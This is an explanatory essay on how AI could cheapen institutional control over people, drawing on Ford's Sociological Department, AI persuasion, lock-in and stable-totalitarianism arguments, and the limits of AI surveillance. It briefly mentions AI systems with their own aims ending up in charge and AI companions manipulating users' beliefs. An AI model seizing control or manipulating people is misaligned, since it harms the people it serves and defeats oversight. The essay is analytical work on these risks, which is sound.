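# Using AI to align people with institutions, and the risks

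## What it means to align people with an institution, and what AI makes cheaper

Companies, schools, armies, parties and states all depend on people who may not share their aims. They spend heavily to bring those people into line by vetting applicants, paying supervisors, training recruits and, in some cases, employing censors. AI can now do part of this work at much lower cost, which raises the question of what happens if making people conform becomes cheap.

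Here, an institution is an organization with its own rules and aims. Aligning people with an institution means getting them to act on those rules and aims, whether or not they believe in them. The term comes from AI research, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Aligning people with an institution can be good or bad. A hospital does it when it gets its surgeons to wash their hands, and a secret police force does it when it gets neighbours to report on each other.

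### Why institutions face the problem

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A person in charge (the principal) relies on someone else (the agent) to act, but the agent has different aims and knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a call-centre manager may want every customer to hear a legal warning before buying. The salesperson earns a commission and would rather skip the warning, and only the salesperson and the customer know whether it was read out. The problem would largely disappear if the salesperson cared about the warning as much as the manager does, or if the manager could hear every call.

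Hiring supervisors moves the problem up a level, because a supervisor is an agent too. Inspectors can be lazy, bribable or fond of the people they inspect, so somebody has to inspect them too. These extra layers have historically made up much of the cost of control.

Aligning people with an institution can produce compliance, which is doing what its rules require, or conviction, which is believing what its leaders want believed. A salesperson who reads the required warning because a reviewer may be listening is complying, whereas one who thinks customers deserve to hear it will keep reading it when no reviewer is there. Conviction is therefore worth more to an institution, but it is much harder to verify, because people who lack it have good reason to pretend. The economist Timur Kuran calls this pretence preference falsification, which means hiding one's real opinion in public for fear of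 the consequences. He used the idea to explain why revolts can surprise even the rebels.

### Four means of control and the labour behind them

Institutions can begin by selecting people who already share their aims, or who at least obey readily. Recruiters, interviewers and referees do this work, as do the officials who keep personnel files in one-party states. Most of the work is reading and talking. A large language model, an AI system trained on text that can read, write and converse, can go through every application and everything an applicant has posted in public, and hold the first interview. Applicants will still know what recruiters hope to hear.

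Monitoring with penalties applies to people who have already joined an institution. Foremen, auditors, call reviewers and informers do the monitoring, though employers' worker-tracking software, often called bossware, has taken over some of it. Before AI, cameras and telephone systems could already record everything cheaply, but a person had to review the recordings, so most went unreviewed. AI replaces that person. Docking wages, dismissing workers and making arrests remain separate jobs.

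Persuasion and teaching aim to produce conviction, or at least habits that last without supervision. Teachers, managers, chaplains and political officers have always had to choose between giving one speech to a thousand people and tailoring an argument to one person. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that AI removes this tradeoff, because a model can adapt its replies to each user's doubts and values during a conversation, and can do this for millions of users at almost no added cost per user.

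Control of information shapes what people can find out, including about each other. Censors, editors, textbook committees and clerks who open the mail do it by hand. A simple filter can block a forbidden word, but catching an allusion or a joke used to require a human reader. Language models can now do this too. When people get their information from an AI assistant, whoever trains it can also shape its answers in advance, so no one has to delete anything later.

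The paper by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues is mostly about the opposite danger, that institutions will break under the strain. Public offices have relied on the effort of writing a comment or filing an appeal to keep submissions few enough for staff to read. One person with a language model can now send thousands of plausible submissions. An agency can respond by having AI sort them, but the paper warns that the sorting system's errors and incentives then help decide who gets heard. Reducing the effort therefore doesn't inherently favour institutions. It gives members of the public new ways to overwhelm an office, which gives the office a reason to install a filter that could later be used for control.

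### When watching is enough to deter

How much watching does compliance take? The basic condition fits on one line. A person complies when

p × F > g

where p is the chance of detection, F the penalty and g the gain from breaking the rule. The units can be money or anything else the person cares about.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a salesperson gains 10 by skipping the legal warning on a call and loses 100 if caught. Skipping is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 10%. A human reviewer who listens to 2% of calls and never misses a breach creates an expected penalty of only 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is too low to deter skipping. A salesperson who skipped the warning on every call would be caught once every 50 calls on average, gaining 500 for every 100 lost. Now suppose that software checks every call and catches 80% of breaches. It is less accurate than the reviewer, but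 it raises the expected penalty to 80, so skipping is no longer worthwhile.

The manager could also have reached 10% detection by hiring five times as many reviewers, at five times the wages, or kept the one reviewer and raised the penalty above 500. But an employer can seldom do anything worse to a worker than dismiss them, which limits how large F can be. Cheap detection makes a larger penalty unnecessary and even allows a smaller one. At 80% detection, any penalty above 12.5 deters. Control through AI could therefore look milder than the control it replaces, because small, nearly certain deductions would take the place of rare, ruinous punishments.

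Mistakes change the sum. Let q be the chance of a false positive, here a penalty for a call on which the salesperson did read the warning. Someone who keeps the rule now expects to lose q × F, so keeping it pays only when

(p − q) × F > g

If the software wrongly flags 5% of clean calls, the left side is 0.75 × 100 = 75, which is still easily enough to deter violations. But an honest salesperson loses an average of 5 per call despite following the rule, and may well quit or stop caring about it. The condition also assumes that people know the odds and weigh them rationally, but they respond to the chance of detection they perceive, which a rumour can raise and a few unpunished breaches can lower. Finally, the calculation covers only compliance, so if the software is switched off, p falls to zero and the penalty no longer gives salespeople a reason to read the warning.

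### What control cost at Ford

The Ford Motor Company did all this unusually thoroughly with human labour. In 1913 it hired 50,448 men to keep an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370%, and on a typical day a tenth of its workers were absent, according to *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986). In January 1914 Henry Ford announced a minimum of five dollars a day, roughly double the old pay. About $2.70 of this was the ordinary wage, and the other $2.30 was a "profit share" that depended mostly on how the worker lived (Loizides and Sonnad, 2004, *Fordist Applied Research in the Era of the Five-Dollar Day*). Workers had to stay off alcohol, keep a clean home, save regularly, take in no boarders and not beat their families, according to *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* (2014), an article from The Henry Ford museum.

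The Sociological Department checked this. Its investigators arrived at workers' homes unannounced and looked into bank deposits, children's school attendance and divorce filings, according to The Henry Ford museum's collection notes (2013). They asked neighbours whether a man drank and what he did in the evenings, and asked to see rent receipts and marriage certificates. A worker who fell short lost the profit share, but got all of it back if he reformed within thirty days. He got back three quarters if he reformed after sixty days, and a quarter after five months. The company dismissed workers who had not reformed after six months.

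Ford needed many people to investigate and teach its workers. Loizides and Sonnad give 100 investigators at the start, 200 at the peak and 52 at the lowest point. Raff and Summers give 150, plus interpreters, drivers and cars, or about one investigator for every 90 workers in the 1913 workforce. The Ford English School, which taught immigrant employees English and civics, began with 20 students and one instructor. By 1916 it had more than 2,200 students and nearly 150 instructors, all of them volunteers from among Ford's foremen, clerks and workmen, according to The Henry Ford. The largest expense was the pay. Ford expected the whole five-dollar scheme to add $10 million to its costs for 1914, about half of projected profits. AI would not reduce the expense of the pay, which made F high in the deterrence condition because a man with a five-dollar job had a lot to lose.

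Raff and Summers think the company could probably monitor effort inside the factory easily, since the jobs were simple. But checking on drinking, savings and lodgers required home visits. Most of the workers spoke no English, and John R. Lee, who ran the department at first, told the investigators that many interpreters had been dishonest or incompetent and that a great many men had probably lost their share through mistranslation. Lee also warned that a home seen on a Monday morning after a Sunday party would look quite different on Tuesday. So the department had its own principal-agent problem and its own false positives, and it might judge a household on a single visit.

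Loizides and Sonnad report that 60% of workers qualified for the profit share in the first quarter of 1914, 87% by the end of the year and about 90% by 1916. Within weeks of the announcement, Ford was boasting of an "epidemic of house cleaning". But this doesn't show that workers had adopted Ford's standards as their own. People who expect an inspector clean their houses whether or not they care about cleanliness, and with $2.30 a day at stake, neighbours had good reason to swear that a worker never drank, even if he did. High turnover did end, but the visits can't explain much of that, because pay had doubled at the same time and jobs in Detroit were getting scarcer.

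The company had largely dissolved the department by 1921. Workers resented the intrusion, and according to The Henry Ford, Ford came to see the arrangement as unsustainable. He later called prying into employees' private concerns out of date. Loizides and Sonnad argue that the department had become redundant because it had already produced the stable, English-speaking workforce the company needed. Meyer (1981), in *The Five Dollar Day*, links the end of Ford's paternalism to world war, labour militancy and political repression. These explanations can all be partly right, and in none of them are the investigators' wages the main reason. The company also kept watching its workers. After 1917 investigators visited a worker once after hiring and then only on request, but by the 1920s "spotters" were covertly observing how workers behaved in public and in private.

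The Ford case therefore supports only part of the worry that AI will make control cheaper. Software could take over much of the work of the investigators, interpreters and instructors, and could check on workers every day instead of once. But it is not clear that software would have ended the resentment, and a company that can watch everyone all the time may provoke more of it.

### Three views of cheap control

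People disagree about where this leads. Some think conformity could become permanent, a lock-in in which nobody can change an institution's power or values any longer. Others think such control undermines itself, because people who fear punishment stop telling those in charge what they need to know. A third view is that some conformity is worth having, as in the example of the surgeons' hands. These views differ on whether compliance can last without conviction, whether AI can produce conviction, whether control still needs the cooperation of human staff, and who gets to set and revise the rules.

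## The case that AI could make conformity permanent

Conformity could become permanent in two ways. People might hold the beliefs an institution wants so firmly, and teach them to their children so reliably, that nobody is left who wants change. Or the people in charge might no longer need anyone else's belief or cooperation, because machines do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Most writers who have analyzed this possibility treat it as a danger to guard against, and several think it is quite unlikely.

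### Groups that persuade their own members

In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labelled speculation, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) expected groups to aim AI persuasion at their own members as well as at outsiders. His examples included software that tests which messages work on whom, recommendation feeds, chatbots, and a "coach" that studies someone's past conversations and advises the user on how to win that person over. An ideological group could use these tools to recruit people and to strengthen its members against rival views, with its own chat logs and email threads as data. Kokotajlo thought this would probably lead to fewer and stronger ideologies, because large groups have the most money and data to improve their tools, and central control of the tools would make splinter groups rarer.

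Kokotajlo argued that software could outdo human propagandists, despite their centuries of experience, because it could get more practice. Some ways of changing a mind take several steps spread over weeks, and no human propagandist has enough conversations with similar people to find out which sequence works, but a system with access to millions of conversations might. He also thought small gains would matter, such as a tool that made a group's ideas spread 10% better.

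He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, defences to improve too, and public reasoning to get somewhat worse without collapsing. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would turn out to matter more than aligning AI itself.

A year later, Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, argued that persuasion has been held back by a shortage of personal interaction time, which AI can supply in bulk. Canvassing in the United States moves few votes, if any, and the studies of propaganda and misinformation that Barnes looked at found small shifts, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But most of the campaigns in those studies reached each person for only minutes a week. Friends and spouses probably change people's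 views much more, and they have years to do it. A companion or assistant that someone talks to every day might influence them about as much as a charismatic, opinionated spouse would, but a company or a state could choose its opinions.

Barnes then describes how AI could push society towards permanent conformity. Ideologies that press believers to convert others and indoctrinate children already have an advantage over competing ones. That advantage is limited because people pass ideas on imperfectly, chance plays a part, and true ideas have some edge over false ones. Better persuasion by AI would weaken these limits, so such ideologies would win more reliably. Parents who feared that someone else's AI would manipulate their children would then have more reason to let them hear only the family's own views.

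A small increase in the share of children who keep their parents' belief might be enough to turn a shrinking group into a growing one. In an invented example, suppose a share r of members' children keep the belief, each member wins c converts on average, and families stay the same size. The group then multiplies by r + c each generation. If r = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9, and about a third of the group remains after ten generations. If AI tutors and companions raise r to 0.98, the multiplier is 1.08, and the group doubles over the same period.

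But if every group raises its retention to 98%, each can recruit only from the 2% who leave the others, and the groups stop growing at each other's expense. Barnes's extreme scenario could end this way, with ideological communities living in isolation and unable to cooperate, or in stable authoritarianism. To take over, an ideology would need to get the tools well before its rivals or have the power to keep the tools from them.

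Barnes had serious doubts about all of this. Our ancestors would have gained from resisting manipulation, so evolution has probably left few easy ways to manipulate people. MKUltra, the secret American research programme on mind control, achieved little. It is easy to train a system on what people say right after a conversation, but much harder to learn whether the conversation changed what they do a year later. People also profess some beliefs mainly to show which group they belong to, and such beliefs are easier to change but matter less. In her view, earlier alarms about technology ruining public reasoning have mostly been wrong.

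Barnes made her forecast in 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading language model. She gave a 15% chance to a system that has an even chance of becoming a person's most trusted source of information, despite a warning that it may lie. She gave 30% each to a companion with the influence of a spouse and to an assistant that people allow to filter most of what they read. She called these "very made-up numbers". Each is the chance that the system becomes possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. Someone could therefore think persuasive companions nearly certain and still give a low number, if they expected strategic AI to arrive at the same time. She judged the threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing power for themselves. Researchers have since begun to measure part of what she estimated by running persuasion trials.

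### What ended earlier regimes

A regime can lose a war even if its whole population believes in it, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked which of the things that ended past regimes would still operate once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They count a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, has become largely predictable. This includes cases where people still have the power to change things, such as a society that has reflected carefully and is unlikely to change its mind.

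They discuss four sources of past instability, and don't claim that the list is complete.

| Source of change | Past example | How advanced AI could remove it | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Nazi Germany after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals | Enough of the world would have to want one |
| Ageing and death | Mao's death allowed Deng Xiaoping to change course | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop human ageing | The AI systems would have to keep the same aims |
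| New technology and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Change would slow once nothing major remained to invent, and a dominant group could outmatch newcomers before then | The group's lead would have to be very large |
| Internal rebellion | Armies launched coups, or stood aside for them | AI systems could replace soldiers and officials | The systems would have to stay loyal and be far stronger than the population |

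AI helps least against foreign rivals, since someone would still have to unite or conquer the world. Finnveden and colleagues reply that world government has been technically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

The economist Bryan Caplan had already made an argument that centered on foreign rivals and didn't involve AI. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he observed that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. In a 2005 preview of the chapter on Econlib, he asked whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. The Soviet Union and China both softened after their most brutal leaders died, so a regime that wants to last needs successors who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, it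 must either let its future leaders learn from them, which can destroy that belief, or fall behind. A world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because its future leaders would have no richer or freer country to look at.

Caplan concluded that the dangerous technologies are those that solve the problem of succession. His example, in a passage that Econlib reprinted in 2015, was genetic testing to keep people disposed to critical thinking out of the ruling party. Using AI to screen candidates' writings would be a cruder way to do this, but it would not require any advance in genetics.

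Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. Caplan, however, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Both can be right if most dictators lose power before they grow old, since ending ageing would then add little to the average. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, confirms that more reform-minded leaders eventually followed both of them. So ending ageing could still help the regimes most relevant to lock-in, even if it hardly helped the typical dictator.

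Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. He admitted on Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could become the excuse for creating such a government.

### Keeping the machines loyal

If AI systems replace ageing leaders and wavering generals, the regime lasts only as long as those systems keep the same aims. Storing the aims reliably is comparatively easy. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a record, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, and uses the version that most copies agree on. The chance that a majority of the copies are corrupted is about 0.03%, and it falls steeply as more copies are added. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect the record from any local disaster.

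Error correction doesn't protect against a system that changes its aims because it has learned something. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. An institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently, and see whether they agree. It could have copies that know less about a subject supervise those that know more. It could also forbid any line of thought that kept turning its systems against their original principles and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their case. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

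All this depends on people learning to give AI systems reliable aims. The authors think a would-be permanent regime needs only a fairly easy version of that problem solved, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant regime could tolerate slow, inefficient safety methods. If nobody solves the problem, they expect AI systems with aims of their own to end up in charge, which would not secure people's freedom either.

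The regime would also have to watch the population. The paper estimates that renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, giving every person on Earth a full-time AI watcher would have cost around $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Ten years of such declines would reduce the annual cost to between about 2% and roughly 100% of 2022 world output. This range is too wide to say much about whether a regime could afford it, though the paper also expects AGI to make the world far richer.

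They doubt that a regime would need to watch people so closely. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving for space to start one. It would have much less reason to control what people think if they couldn't threaten it. The most durable regime in this literature might therefore demand rather little conformity, because its subjects would only have to obey a few absolute prohibitions and it wouldn't need to persuade them of anything.

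Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but leave open how likely it is. They say perhaps almost nobody would choose to build one that its founders couldn't later change. They also see good uses for stability, such as protecting basic rights, or fixing everything in place except what people decide by voting. They are most confident about a civilization that stagnates on Earth for millions of years, since stagnation removes most reasons for values to change. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens.

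### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control of states, economies and cultures without a dictator. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work. A state needs taxes, an educated workforce and soldiers, and this need has pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, who can refuse orders. The paper suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen a state without it.

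AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or content, and one with automated security forces has less reason to fear that its orders will be refused. The obvious remedies can make things worse. Paying an income to people whom AI has put out of work gives the state more leverage over them and leaves them with less influence over it. Cultures have faced a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going even after it had ruined its believers.

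The paper cites rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This comparison supports only half of the argument, because oil money frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers but not on soldiers. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1979, and his regime still fell once the army declared itself neutral. The other half of the argument depends on whether AI can also replace soldiers and police. The outcome also differs from Caplan's, since nobody has to choose the values that win, and human rulers could lose influence along with everyone else.

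### The premises

Together, these authors supply an argument with seven premises.

1. Institutions will use AI to tighten their hold on people, including on their own members. (Empirical.)
2. AI can produce lasting conviction if it spends enough time with someone, and can help pass beliefs to the next generation with little loss. (Empirical.)
3. Where conviction fails, AI monitoring and censorship can secure compliance at a bearable cost, without depriving the institution of the honest information and willing work it needs. (Empirical.)
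4. AI can replace the people whose cooperation control now requires, such as soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. (Empirical, but mostly about future systems.)
5. The AI systems that do this work will keep the same aims indefinitely. (Technical.)
6. No outside rival survives to defeat the institution, outcompete it or show its members a better life. (A political forecast.)
7. Those in charge want permanence, or drift into it, and leave no way to revise the rules. (A political forecast.)

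The argument needs only one of two routes to work. AI could make soldiers sincerely believe in the regime, or machines could replace the soldiers, in which case the regime wouldn't need anyone to believe in it. Evidence that AI is bad at changing minds would therefore weaken the argument without defeating it, as would evidence that armies will stay human. To defeat it, a critic has to show that both routes fail or challenge something they share, such as the assumption that the regime has no rivals.

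That shared premise also limits which institutions the argument covers. An employer has competitors, and its workers can leave, as Ford's did in huge numbers before the company doubled their pay. A company could make its staff conform for years, but not permanently unless it had something like the power of a state or every other employer used the same methods. The same is largely true of schools and churches that people are free to leave.

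### Has every regime changed in the end?

The natural objection is that past predictions of eternal empires have all been wrong. The overview *Stable totalitarianism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states end. Anyone who argues that AI could make conformity permanent has to explain why the next such state would not end in one of these ways.

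The record is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because some of the changes depended on luck. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan called China "amazingly lucky" to get a pragmatist like Deng after Mao instead of another fanatic. More importantly, past regimes had rivals, mortal leaders and human armies, so we can't tell from their history how often regimes without these would fall.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. A regime with a steady 1% chance of falling each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% but halves every fifty years, as the regime automates its army and learns to keep its machines loyal. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and the chance that the regime never falls is a little under 50%. Finnveden and colleagues describe this kind of path, in which an institution could first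 make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to work out how to survive for a few centuries.

The objection regains some force if one source of change can't be removed. Adding a fixed risk of 0.1% a year to the falling one lowers the chance of lasting a thousand years to about 18%, and the chance of lasting ten thousand to close to zero. Literal permanence therefore requires removing every lasting source of change, including any that nobody has thought of, and no historical evidence could show that this had been done. A regime needs much less to last several centuries, and the difference between that and permanence would hardly matter to anyone born under it.

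## The case that AI control over people undermines itself

The argument for permanent conformity assumes that AI can identify the people who threaten a regime, and that leaders who use it will keep getting honest information. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, dispute both assumptions. They accept that AI makes repression cheaper and does some jobs well, such as recognizing a known suspect or filtering predictable phrases. But they doubt that it can search a whole population for dangerous people nobody yet suspects. They also think much of its power over people comes from an exaggerated belief in what it can detect.

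### False alarms and missed threats

A system for identifying dangerous people gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies action. Lowering the threshold helps the police catch more real threats, but they also seize more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They expect rulers to swing between strict and lax settings, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". A ruler tightens control at a tense moment, the arrests of innocent people cause anger, and the ruler loosens control again, which gives real opponents room to organize.

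The dilemma is much worse when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are threats, with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means that it flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of harmless people. It then flags

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 threats

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 harmless people

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat, even though the system is right about 99% of the people it scans. This is because the base rate, the share of the population who are threats, is low. If 1% of the million were threats, the same system would flag 9,900 threats and 9,900 harmless people, so half of its alarms would be correct. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that data mining could find credit card fraud because about 1% of American cards were stolen and used each year, but that terrorist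 plots were too rare.

The police must either ignore most of the 10,000 false alarms or spend time investigating them. If they let the software act alone, they will punish large numbers of innocent people. Anastasopoulos told Selcuk Gultasli in an interview that people whom a system falsely labels as threats may become threats because of it. In the example, if just one in a thousand of them did, there would be as many new threats as the system had caught.

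But the base rate depends on whom the regime is looking for. Ten in a million might be right for assassins, but a government looking for everyone who dislikes it is after a much more common trait. If 100,000 of the million are critics, the system finds 99,000 of them and raises 9,000 false alarms. Schneier made a similar point about American mass surveillance in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*. He thought it was useless for finding terrorists but useful for monitoring political opposition.

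The evidence for whiplash is weaker than the arithmetic. The main example is China's sudden retreat from its Covid controls after the White Paper protests of 2022, but officials had built those controls to find infections, and the economy was also under strain. Chinese platforms must file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state, which shows that officials care about how these algorithms are set, but not that they keep swinging between extremes.

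### Would checking again solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true of a single test with a fixed error rate, but the police can test people more than once. Suppose everyone flagged gets a second check that is also 99% accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first check's.

| Checks passed through | Threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged |
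|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 |

Each check removes 99% of the remaining false alarms and loses only 1% of the real threats. After three checks, the police would have a list of about eleven people, nearly all of them real threats, and the dilemma would almost disappear.

Real checks help less than this because their errors are correlated. A man who buys a lot of fertilizer, writes angry posts about the government and has a cousin in an exile group may be a harmless gardener, but his file gives every model the same grounds for flagging him. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms are people like him, whom every check flags. The second check then leaves 1,090 harmless people on the list instead of 100, and the third leaves 1,001 instead of 1, so a fourth would remove almost no one.

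Language models do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in a thousand. They were all wrong on 51. Kohli estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth with the formula

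k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

Buying models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors, and better models may share more of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the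 usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these experiments involved looking for dissidents, but they make it unlikely that a police force could get three independent checks by showing the same file to three models.

The institution would do better to collect new evidence about the people it has flagged, and AI has made this cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that read someone's anonymous posts and searched the web for the author, at $1 to $4 per person. At that price, looking into all 10,000 false alarms would cost at most about $40,000.

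Reading the context also helped. Another of their tests matched accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of the guesses correct. A simple similarity search found 4.4% of the matches. When a model also reasoned about the likeliest candidates, the share rose to 45.1%. So better AI found ten times as many people without raising the rate of wrong guesses.

The paper also reports that if only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find 9% of the matches, and 90% of its guesses would be correct. This is weak evidence against the argument from rarity. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so to be right 90% of the time it could make only one wrong guess in the whole million. Lermen and colleagues tested 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

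Identifying someone is also different from predicting what they will do. An investigator can confirm a name by checking whether the details fit. But no one can yet check a prediction that a person will join a revolt next year, and if the police arrest that person today, they will never learn whether the prediction was right. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore underestimate AI's ability to uncover plots that leave traces, but they have a stronger case about predicting who will rebel.

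### Rulers who can live with false alarms

The calibration dilemma assumes that jailing harmless people costs a ruler something. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, describe a dictator who may knowingly accept that cost. In their model, the regime falls if enemies make up too large a share of the population, and the secret police identify enemies imperfectly. To stay in power, the dictator has to kill, imprison or exile a share m of the population:

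m = (α − θ) / (s − θ)

Here α is the share of enemies in the population, θ is the largest share the regime can survive, and s is the share of people labelled as enemies who really are enemies.

Suppose 10% of people are enemies of a regime that can survive 5%. If the police label people correctly 90% of the time, the dictator removes 11% of the population, and half of the people removed are harmless. If the police are right 99% of the time, the dictator removes less than 6%, and only about one in twelve is harmless. Better AI would therefore spare many innocent people under such a ruler. But the model also implies that better information makes repression more attractive compared with holding elections.

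Gregory and colleagues apply the model to Stalin. In 1930–32 and 1937–38, tribunals outside the ordinary courts had 715,272 people executed and sent 928,892 to camps for "counter-revolutionary" offences, about 1.5% of Soviet adults in all. The model assumes that arrests never turn neutral people into enemies, but in reality there was widespread backlash. The secret police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations in 1930, when Stalin was forcing peasants onto collective farms and deporting the better-off ones. Special forces helped put the resistance down, and the regime survived. False alarms can make people furious without threatening a ruler who has enough loyal troops.

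False alarms also don't seem to have stopped officials from acting in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. According to a leaked bulletin described in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the surveillance system flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in the south of the region within six days in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin called education and training centres and criminally detained another 706, together about two thirds of those flagged.

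Some of this screening didn't involve prediction. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed records of police software that searched 1.2 million phones in the regional capital for any of about 50,000 listed files. The software found matches on about 1,400 phones. Of the roughly 1,000 different files it found, 57% were common religious material, such as readings of the Quran, and 4% called for violence. This kind of search makes few technical mistakes, because a phone either contains a listed file or doesn't, so the danger to innocent people came from what the police had put on the list. Most of these files led to the wrong people if the aim was to find terrorists, but the police may not have seen them as errors if they wanted to intimidate a religious minority.

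Employers have more reason to worry about false alarms than such a regime does, because wrongly accused workers can quit and warn others not to apply.

### When people know what is measured

A model trained on data about last year's dissidents flags people who say similar things, go to the same places and meet the same people. Once the police act on these signals, other people learn to avoid giving them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern later put in its most familiar form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

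In China, people get past censors with homophones, euphemisms and puns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Elsewhere, people leave their phones at home or switch to private chats. The police can retrain their models, but people adapt again. Yang writes in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that frightened people leave less useful data to train on. However, Yang's model became significantly more accurate with uncensored Twitter posts, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023).

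Goodhart's law matters most when the thing measured is only a stand-in for what the institution wants. If software checks whether a salesperson has read out a legal warning, the simplest way to pass is to read the warning, which is what the manager wanted. A regime that bans a slogan also gets what it wanted when people stop writing it. But no one can observe disloyalty directly, and people can drop every outward sign of it without becoming loyal. Goodhart's law is therefore a stronger objection to predicting revolt than to enforcing rules.

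AI also makes evasion harder, because a language model can often work out what a new pun means from the rest of the conversation. The agents in the study by Lermen and colleagues relied on details such as jobs and interests, which people reveal without thinking and can't easily stop revealing. Even when evasion works, dissidents who use coded language with people they already trust will find it hard to recruit strangers, and a phone left at home on the day of a protest may itself look suspicious.

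A government could keep the signals it watches for secret so that nobody knows what to avoid. But this weakens deterrence, since people can't obey a rule they haven't heard of. The government can try to compensate by persuading people that it sees everything.

### Distorted information from below

Rulers also depend on officials who have reasons to mislead them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials will hide alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems exaggerate how well the systems work. As a result, the numbers that reach rulers may look precise but be wrong.

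Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, found some of this in China. They obtained internal messages between an agency that monitored citizens' online complaints and the officials above it. According to Stanford News (2018), city officials were less likely to pass upward complaints about official misconduct, such as embezzlement or violence, than complaints about pollution or education.

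Stalin's terror shows the opposite distortion. An order of July 1937 set regional quotas that added up to 75,950 executions, and invited regional police chiefs to ask for more. Gregory and colleagues report that almost 387,000 people had been executed by the end of the campaign. Anyone who used these figures to measure disloyalty would have greatly overestimated it.

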